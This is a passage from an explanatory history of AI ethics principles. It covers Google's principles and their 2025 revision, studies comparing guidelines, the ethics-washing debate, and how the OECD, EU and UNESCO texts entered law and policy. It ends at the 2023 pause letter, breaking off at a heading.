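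Pichai published the AI principles six days later. The seven objectives resemble those in other codes, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Most other codes only described how companies would build AI, but Google's also listed four applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

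The pledge was narrower than the employees had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google had also said its technology in Maven was for non-offensive uses, so it could have argued that Maven complied with the new rule on weapons.

Google's principles affected some of its decisions. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. That December it decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had settled questions about misuse. In March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on the principles, but dissolved it little more than a week later after employees protested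 against one of the members.

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments which share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles still include human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But an employee could have checked a weapons contract against the old list, whereas applying the new principles requires someone to interpret international law.

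### What business asked of governments

Companies addressed their codes to themselves or to developers in general, while their trade associations addressed governments. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, published ten AI principles in September 2019. It asked governments to pay for research, train workers, open public data to companies, protect intellectual property and let data cross borders freely. It also asked them to consider whether existing laws covered a use of AI before adding new rules, and to reserve stricter regulation for higher-risk applications.

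The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, had taken a similar position in 2017, when it urged governments to be cautious about new laws and taxes that might hold AI back. Much of this is reasonable, since laws on fraud or discrimination apply whether or not a company uses AI. Still, neither association proposed a specific new duty for its own members. The Chamber changed its position somewhat in March 2023, when a commission it had set up called for risk-based regulation of AI.

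### How far the codes agree

As codes multiplied, researchers began to compare them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for guidelines of every kind and found 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. They coded the wording of each and grouped related terms into eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. In 2020, Fjeld and four co-authors published a comparison of 36 prominent documents, sorting their contents into eight themes. Hagendorff focused on guidelines that mattered in international debate and counted an issue as present only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short texts. The final version of his paper covers 22 guidelines, and its figures appear in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

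| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and co-authors, 36 documents | Hagendorff, 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |

The same five themes recur in all three samples, but the percentages depend on how the researchers chose and coded their documents. The share of documents that mention privacy, for example, ranges from 56% to 97%. Jobin and colleagues included many documents on narrow subjects, such as radiology or self-driving cars, whose writers had less reason to cover every theme. Their "justice and fairness" category also includes more than a dozen terms, from diversity to the right to a remedy, so two documents can both count towards it without sharing any idea.

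Corrêa and colleagues tried to avoid choosing documents just because they were well known. They merged two public collections of AI guidelines and searched the web for more, which gave them 200 documents. Team members divided these up and recorded the principles in each, along with the words that defined them. One person checked all the records. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups, and the five most common were again transparency, safety and reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability.

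Guidelines that name the same principles often disagree about what those principles require. Jobin and colleagues found that writers who called for transparency wanted developers to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and the money invested in it. Data protection authorities and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some guidelines made developers responsible for what AI does, others made whole institutions or the industry responsible, and they disagreed over whether an AI system itself could be held to account. Corrêa and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about fairness. One document defines it as AI offering social and economic opportunities to everybody, and another only as AI not harming people unjustly. A company that sells an expensive but unbiased product would satisfy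 the second definition but not the first.

National differences can be just as large. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example on privacy from Fjeld's team. A 2018 Chinese white paper allowed for AI that obtains more information about people than they have agreed to share, while an Indian government discussion paper called for a campaign to make people aware enough to give real consent.

The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied sets of personal data to reduce bias, while privacy requires giving people more control over that data. The guidelines rarely indicated which principle should take priority, so a developer could comply with the privacy principle by collecting less data about a minority group and produce a system that works badly for that group.

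Most of the documents in every sample come from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and none came from an individual African or South American country, or from China. Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents, but only seven came from Latin America, one from Africa and one from India. Part of the gap is due to the search, since the team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and may not have known where to look. They also mention that 17 of the 55 members of the African Union had laws on data protection and privacy, so a country without AI guidelines may still have rules that apply to AI.

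Economic risks received less attention than privacy or bias. Eight of the 21 guidelines reviewed in the first version of Hagendorff's paper discussed the future of employment, including the Partnership on AI's tenets and the Beijing principles. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in only six of their 84 documents, usually in connection with job losses, a social safety net or sharing the gains from AI. Only one of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed, a 2018 report by the research institute AI Now, discussed the hidden burdens of AI, such as energy use and the low-paid work of labeling training data.

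Long-term risk was even rarer, though estimates of how rare differ. Hagendorff wrote in 2019 that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats. That is wrong, because his sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which addresses existential risk. It also included the OpenAI charter and the Beijing principles, which deal with AGI or superintelligence. He suggested that people without technical experience, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, feared superintelligence, while "real" experts found the idea rather absurd. But the AI researchers Russell and Bengio had both signed the Asilomar principles.

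Corrêa and colleagues classified documents by the kind of risk that motivated them. About 47% dealt mainly with present problems such as discrimination, 52% with both present and future ones, and only 1.5%, or three documents, mainly with long-term risks. The middle group is hard to interpret because a document could qualify by mentioning job displacement or the environment without mentioning extinction. Academic institutions wrote two of the three long-term documents and a non-profit wrote the other, but three documents are too few to show which kind of organisation worried most about long-term risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a different comparison, in which corporate documents mentioned AGI much more than other documents did, and privacy and security much less.

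### Whether a code changes what people do

Only 2% of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' sample offered practical tools for applying the principles, so developers mostly had to work out for themselves what a code required. One research team tested how reading a code affected developers.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.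 All participants then considered 11 situations in random order and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The researchers took most of the situations from dilemmas that developers had described online. They based another on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took code home and soon afterwards left for the competitor. In the researchers' version, participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

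Reading the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result also held among students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company.

Hagendorff cites this experiment as evidence that codes have almost no effect, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a very large effect is unlikely. In some situations there was little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 34 students who had not seen the code would have taken the data home, and none of the 29 who had seen it would have. In another situation, also about intellectual property, 35 of 49 professionals with the code chose the first option (71%), compared with 28 of 56 without it (50%). That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. However, a study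 with groups of this size will miss a true difference of 20 percentage points about half the time, so a moderate effect remains possible.

It also tested a single reading of a code at an imaginary company, where nobody could be promoted or dismissed for following it. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect.

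News stories may have been more persuasive. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to agree to write it. The researchers had not assigned anyone to read about Volkswagen, so the students who mentioned it may already have cared more about ethics. In comments to his university, NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining a code admirable and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

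Later research has relied more on surveys and interviews than on experiments. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. They found that even fairly senior engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because they feared for their jobs or their employers had reasons to carry on. If that is typical, engineers are seldom held back by not knowing the right principle, and another ethics code would not remove the obstacles they face.

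### Ethics washing and the replies to it

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gives a more general reason to expect little from principles. AI codes had converged on principles much like the four classic ones in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Mittelstadt argues that this similarity is misleading because AI development lacks four things that make the principles work in medicine.

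First, AI development lacks medicine's common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer at an advertising company works for an employer whose profits may depend on keeping users online longer than is good for them. AI development also has no long professional history from which shared norms of good conduct could develop. It lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice, so a team that has promised fairness must still decide how to measure it. Finally, it lacks strong legal and professional accountability. Developers do not need a licence to train a model, so they cannot lose one for causing harm, as doctors can.

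Mittelstadt concludes that it is too early to celebrate the consensus on principles. According to the summary of his argument in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the wording becomes more abstract as more parties have to accept it, until everyone can agree on "fair" while meaning different things by it. This fits what Jobin and colleagues found. It also suggests that the remedy is law, licensing and professional training rather than better wording, and governments and professions could still create all three for AI.

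The charge of ethics washing concerns companies' motives. Hagendorff argues that companies publish codes partly to persuade legislators that self-regulation is enough. He gives the example of the Partnership on AI, saying that companies can point to their membership whenever someone proposes binding rules. He adds that when companies ask for laws, as Google did in 2019, they ask in vague terms.

He does not identify a bill that failed because of a code. The European Commission proposed binding rules for AI in April 2021, soon after the boom, and Corrêa and colleagues cite a count of AI-related bills that rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Codes may still have delayed or softened some laws, but they did not prevent legislation everywhere.

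Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said in its resignation letter that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly, and that civil society groups had a shrinking role in the partnership. Access Now had also come to favour a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the partnership was unlikely to support because its members included companies that sold facial recognition.

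The partnership had sometimes taken a clear position. In 2019 it advised US courts not to rely solely on risk-assessment software like COMPAS when deciding whom to detain. But the large technology companies that founded the partnership were not the main suppliers of such software, so the advice had little effect on their business. Access Now complained about the companies' own conduct, and its complaint is more informative than an outsider's suspicion because Access Now had taken part in the partnership's work.

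Defenders of codes reply that employees can use them. A company can easily dismiss a worker's objection to a contract as personal politics, but it is harder to dismiss one that quotes the company's published promise. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, arguing that such work went against its AI principles. This use of the code also gave management a reason to change it, and nine months later Google removed the passage on weapons.

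Companies can also use principles as a standard for internal checks. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague and offer little accountability, but proposes that a company's auditors test each system against the company's declared principles before release. If the principle is to avoid unfair bias, the auditors list the ways the product could treat people unfairly and check for them. The proposal came largely from researchers at Google, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team. Their departures showed a weakness in the proposal, which is that internal auditors depend on the company they audit for their salaries, however clear its principles are. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.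 Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on handling company files.

Principles can also be defended as an early stage of more exact rules. *From What to How* (2019) concedes that the gap between principles and practice is large and that the consensus is fragile, but argues that people would find it harder to design AI systems together without a common framework. The IEEE has done the most to fill the gap. While its volunteers were still writing *Ethically Aligned Design*, it began work on a series of technical standards numbered from 7000.

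IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a procedure in which a project team identifies the people a system will affect, finds out which values matter to them, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. The standard does not prescribe the values. IEEE 7001, from the same year, defines graded levels of transparency for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. A manufacturer can specify, for example, that an investigator must be able to recover a record of what a robot did before a crash, which is far more precise than saying that AI should be transparent. The International Organization for Standardization adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022, which makes it easier for buyers around the world to require it in contracts. Both standards are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them.

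## How the OECD and UNESCO principles entered law, 2019 to 2026

While companies were writing their codes, governments negotiated AI principles at the OECD, which adopted them in May 2019. By the end of 2024, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Strasbourg had copied wording from the principles, mainly the definition of an AI system, into two statutes and a treaty. The clearest case of ethical principles becoming legal duties began instead with guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission.

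### The OECD's ten principles

The OECD's digital policy committee, a body of government delegates, agreed in May 2018 to set up the expert group that prepared the principles. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group, whose members included staff of Microsoft and IBM and the American privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg. The group met twice in Paris, once in Massachusetts and once in Dubai. According to the OECD, the committee approved the draft at a special meeting in mid-March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, eight months after the experts first met. The 42 countries that adopted the principles (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019) were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partners: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

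The first half of the text contains five values-based principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that build, deploy or operate AI systems. The first, on inclusive growth and well-being, is that AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality. The second is respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and labour rights. The third, transparency, is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output. The fourth is that systems should work properly even when someone foreseeably misuses them. The fifth, accountability, is that developers and operators should keep records of data and decisions so that people can later find out why a system behaved as it did.

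Most of these principles include a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context" or "consistent with the state of the art". A bank whose system refuses a loan could decide that a one-line reason is appropriate, and the text gives the customer no basis for demanding more.

The second half contains five recommendations to governments. Governments should invest in AI research and open data; provide the computing power, networks and data sharing that AI needs; and set policies that let companies test new systems under supervision. They should also train workers and support those who lose their jobs, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards. The first three recommendations are largely about getting more AI built and used, which helps explain why governments that disagreed about regulation, including the first Trump administration, could all accept the text.

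### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD's council replaced the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. Many of the 2024 changes responded to generative AI. Under the revised principles, AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies, and guard against misuse as well as harm from intended uses. The council also added intellectual property and labour rights to the list of risks to manage, and social protection to the measures for displaced workers.

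The council also moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because they matter as much for fairness or privacy as for safety. After governments discussed the possible loss of human control over AI at the British safety summit of November 2023, the council added the clause on overriding, repairing or shutting down harmful systems, as OECD (2024) explains in the five-year review that led to the revision.

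Under the 2019 transparency principle, people harmed by a system should receive plain, easily understood information about the factors and logic behind its output, so that they can challenge it. The revised wording extends plain information to everyone the system affects and adds the sources of its data, but only "where feasible and useful". Developers often cannot explain a single output of a large neural network, so they could argue that a plain explanation isn't feasible. People harmed by a system should still get information that lets them challenge the output, but it no longer has to be plain.

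### The G20 version and the adherents

In June 2019 the G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy, meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, annexed the OECD's ten principles to their statement under the title G20 AI Principles. In the statement, the G20 "supports" the five values but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them. G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of the month, and later G20 declarations referred back to them. Through the G20, the OECD's wording reached China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had adhered to the original. The G20 set up no procedure to check whether its members followed the principles.

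In December 2023 the OECD Recommendation on AI had 46 adherents, made up of the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and the OECD now puts the total at 47. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes the kingdom as one of ten non-members to adopt the recommendation, which would make the total 48, but the OECD's figure implies nine.

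Governments may adhere to the recommendation as much because they want to join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) as because they agree with the text. GPAI, an international body that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, expects new members to show their commitment to the recommendation by adhering to it, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. The OECD records that Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, eight months after adhering.

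### One definition in four legal texts

Three legal texts use one of the two versions of the OECD's definition of AI. The US National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law in January 2021. The European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty date from 2024. Legislators have a good reason to copy an existing definition, because companies that sell in several countries can then apply one test to determine which computer programs the laws cover.

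| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2019 |
| How outputs arise | Not specified | The system "infers" from its input how to generate them | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | The system builds models "in an automated manner" and draws inferences from them |
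| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2019 |
| Environments influenced | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023, with "may" for "can" | As OECD 2019 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary" in autonomy | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 | Omitted |
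| Adapting after release | Omitted | Systems "vary" in this | System "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 | Omitted |

The OECD's own changes widened the definition in two places and narrowed it in one. The words "human-defined objectives" suit a chess program, whose designers specify what counts as winning, better than a chatbot, whose objectives come from training data and human ratings and are never fully written down. The new wording, "explicit or implicit" objectives, covers both. Adding "content" makes clear that the definition includes image generators, whose pictures are not predictions, recommendations or decisions in the ordinary sense.

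The word "infers" narrows the definition of an AI system. A program that calculates housing benefit using a fixed formula written by officials arguably met the 2019 definition, since it makes decisions for an objective that humans defined. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so the program is not an AI system under the Act. The OECD's recommendation also uses "infers", but without that preamble, so it is less certain whether the recommendation covers the program.

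EU legislators also combined the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions of an AI system. The 2023 text mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. The EU put the 2019 phrase on autonomy inside the definition, so a program with no independence from human involvement is not an AI system under the Act. Adaptiveness is optional, because a system only "may" exhibit it, so a company cannot avoid the Act by freezing a model before release.

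The Council of Europe's treaty uses the OECD's wording almost unchanged, and its explanatory report credits the OECD. The treaty replaces "can influence" with "may influence", which has no obvious practical effect.

The US Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system and added three steps from a longer description published by the OECD's expert group. That description allowed models to be built automatically or by hand. Congress kept only the automatic option, so a medical program whose rules doctors wrote by hand fits the American definition less easily than the experts' description.

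The change in the EU's definition of AI is the best evidence that the OECD's work altered a law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as software developed with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. In the final Act, legislators changed the test for what the law covers by dropping the list and following the OECD's definition almost word for word.

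The EU also influenced the OECD's definition. The Commission's proposal listed "content" among the outputs of AI more than two years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments, which the OECD adopted that November. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and the OECD gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for preferring "physical". The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition, but this leaves out how much the EU contributed, and the American statute still has the version that the OECD replaced.

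### From the EU's ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. The experts published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and finished the guidelines in April 2019. The final version sets seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and sound data governance, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

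When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it wrote in the accompanying memorandum that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or grade exams. The memorandum is much stronger evidence of the guidelines' influence than the reference in the Act's preamble, because the drafters explained in it where the requirements came from.

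The Act is much more detailed than the guidelines, for example on human oversight. The guidelines recommend that people be able to oversee a system and decide when to use it. The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. If the system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anybody acts on it.

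Robustness, data governance, transparency and record-keeping also became duties for high-risk systems. Fairness became a duty only in part, through a requirement to examine training data for bias. Environmental well-being remained mostly voluntary, covered by codes of conduct that the Act encourages companies to adopt.

The group had also considered red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should prohibit. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on a list of them, which included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. In April 2019, he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that Ala-Pietilä had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision had then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The final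 text refers to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger said that only four of the 52 members were ethicists and called the result ethics washing, although he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

The group's own documents contain its defence. The guidelines state that they are not a substitute for regulation and do not aim to deter it. They still discuss mass scoring and covert AI as concerns, and they support the European Parliament's resolution against autonomous weapons. In June 2019 the group published separate policy recommendations that called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. On this view, prohibitions belonged in advice to legislators rather than in guidance for developers. This answers the charge that the group ignored the red lines, but not Metzinger's account of how the wording changed.

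Of the three red lines that Metzinger named, only the one on social scoring later became law. The AI Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm. The Commission's proposal covered only scoring by public authorities, but the final law also covers companies. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It permits systems that people cannot fully understand, subject to duties such as human oversight when they are high-risk. Many civil society groups also campaigned for bans while the EU was preparing the law, so the ban can't be credited to Metzinger or the expert group alone.

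### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership than the OECD. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and governments negotiated the final text the following year. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time.

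The recommendation contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including health, education, gender, culture and the environment. It is firmer than the OECD's text on some prohibited uses, stating that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China, which has one of the world's largest state surveillance systems, was among the countries that adopted the recommendation.

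UNESCO's recommendation describes AI systems loosely, as ones that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. UNESCO deliberately did not settle on a single definition, which makes the recommendation less likely to become outdated but also less useful to legislators who need a test for what a law covers.

A UNESCO recommendation isn't binding, but under the organisation's constitution, member states must submit it to their competent national authorities within a year and report on what they have done. UNESCO also developed a readiness assessment to help governments apply the text. A national team collects information on a country's laws, society, education and research, economy, and technical infrastructure, consults officials and others, and writes a report with recommendations. Its questions include whether the country has a data protection law and how many people have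 internet access.

Chile was the first country to complete an assessment, in 2023. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent a bill on AI to Congress. UNESCO hopes that assessments will lead to legislation, as this one may have, but the bill sorts AI systems into risk categories much as the EU does, so the assessment was at most one of its sources. By 2025 UNESCO was reporting that more than 70 countries were using the method, but that figure includes countries that had not yet completed their assessments.

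### What governments report about themselves

The OECD has reviewed the use of its principles three times. The 2021 review covered the five recommendations to governments, the 2023 review added regulation and examples for all ten principles, and the third review was the 2024 report to the council. All three relied heavily on what governments reported. Twice a year the OECD invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a database, which held 1,020 initiatives in January 2024. For the 2024 report, it also sent its government delegates a questionnaire about the difficulties they had faced.

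The OECD concluded in 2024 that governments were implementing the principles, and it repeatedly found that "evidence indicates progress" on individual principles. It counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy and three more preparing one, compared with a few countries in 2017. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye said their strategies drew on the principles.

Some of the policies that the OECD cited as evidence of implementation are older than its principles. Its examples of progress on transparency include a French law on algorithms in government and the EU's data protection regulation. Both date from 2016, so they cannot have implemented principles that ministers adopted in 2019. Canada, France and Germany also had national AI strategies before the principles existed. These policies show that governments already agreed with much of the text, which may be why they accepted it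 so quickly.

Other examples did not last. Canada's proposed AI and data act, which the report cites several times, lapsed in January 2025. In the same month, President Trump revoked the executive order that the report cites on workers' rights.

OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* makes the stronger claim that governments had reported over 1,000 initiatives "that follow the OECD AI Principles". When an official enters a research grant in the database, the entry shows only that the grant exists. Showing that the principles changed a policy would require an earlier draft that differs from the final one, as with the EU's definition, or an account from the people who wrote the policy.

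Most governments that answered the questionnaire reported positive results from adhering. They said the main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures, followed by a lack of technical knowledge and money. They saw cyberattacks and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI. The OECD found few initiatives to monitor AI's effect on employment and called for more work on the number, quality and inclusiveness of jobs.

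An outside ranking avoids some of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, first rated 30 countries on 12 measures in 2021 and covered 75 countries a year later. Its criteria include the implementation of UNESCO's recommendation. The centre's staff and volunteers judge the countries, so governments don't assess themselves. However, the centre's founder, Marc Rotenberg, helped write the OECD principles, and a country earns credit simply for endorsing them.

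The OECD (2026) published its own index in February 2026, which combines many indicators into a score for each country. The OECD explains that the index concentrates on the five recommendations to governments. A country could therefore score well through research and computing power even if its AI systems were unfair or impossible to explain. The OECD's list of official documents that cite its AI work includes a March 2026 speech by Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, who used the index as a source of data on the euro area's economy. Such a citation shows that the OECD's work is useful to economists, but it is not evidence that a government changed a policy.

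### Current practice and the 2026 toolkit

Better evidence comes from asking governments about specific procedures. For OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), 36 member countries answered questions about their own use of AI in 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. Of the 36 governments, 35 used AI for at least one purpose, and all had some kind of safeguard, such as guidelines or an advisory body. Far fewer had the procedures that the principles imply:

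| Procedure in government | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment required before a system goes into use | 14 |
| Internal review committee | 12 |
| Audit after a system goes into use | 11 |
| Formal standard for transparency about algorithms | 11 |
| Any measurement of the impact of AI uses | 10 |
| Way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 |

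Fewer than a third of the governments in this survey audited their AI systems once they were in use, five years after ministers adopted a principle of accountability. These governments also reported their own practices, but they had little reason to hide an audit or register they could have claimed credit for, so the low figures are fairly credible. The figures do not cover private companies, and they predate most of the AI Act's duties. The OECD expects European governments to improve as these duties take effect.

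The OECD has since put more effort into practical advice. In early 2026 it issued guidance for companies on finding and managing the risks of the AI they develop or use. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for business, calls this guidance the most comprehensive available. The OECD released the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit for governments in June 2026.

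The toolkit has two working parts. An official first answers questions about the country's policies in six areas, such as data governance or education, and receives a list of gaps. A search tool then finds policies from other countries that address those gaps. OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* gives the example of a ministry that has an AI strategy but no formal oversight and no AI training for public servants. The ministry could look up how neighbouring countries arranged both. A third part, with guidance on carrying out each policy, was still being prepared at launch.

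The OECD consulted officials in Africa, Asia and Latin America while designing the toolkit. They wanted help rather than a ranking, and said that national plans were easy to match to the principles but hard to carry out. The OECD therefore organised the questions by policy area instead of by principle, partly to signal that the toolkit is not a compliance audit. Officials can answer that a measure is absent, planned, in progress or in place, and nobody checks their answers.

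This makes governments more willing to use the toolkit, but it also means the results cannot show whether those governments follow the principles. The search tool has a similar limit because it draws on 2,297 initiatives that governments submitted voluntarily and that the OECD does not vet for effectiveness. A minister could therefore copy a policy that failed. A launch article on the OECD site, written from the point of view of Costa Rica, which supports the project, proposes a stricter test. The writer expects to be able to name, by mid-2027, concrete cases in which the toolkit moved a country "from principle to practice".

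## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The principles that companies and governments adopted before 2023 contain very little about human extinction. In March 2023, researchers and business leaders called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly named human extinction as a risk of the technology they were building.

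The main change was in the technology. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on almost any subject. Microsoft built a version of it into its search engine in February, and Google shortened its internal reviews to release AI products faster. In March OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored in the bottom tenth. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, had expected machines more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. He stopped believing that, and in May he left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

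### What the pause letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. The institute dated it 22 March 2023 and released it about a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The letter also agreed with a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

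During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is far stricter than anything in earlier AI principles. In a footnote, the institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for it and cited the OECD principles, but those have no legal force, and their standard is only that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk.

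The institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not published the model's size or how much computation it took to train, so a competitor could not have worked out whether its next model would exceed the limit. Test scores would not have helped, since developers can't test a model until they have trained it. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute suggested limiting the computation in a training run, which a company can estimate in advance, but did not propose a figure. It also explained that companies could keep selling their existing models.

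The letter also included seven longer-term measures:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media and leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

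This list is much more concrete than the Asilomar principles, which did not call for any new institution. The list covers economic risk only in its last item and does not propose taxes, benefits or retraining. Elsewhere the letter asks whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones".

### Who signed, and what the laboratories did

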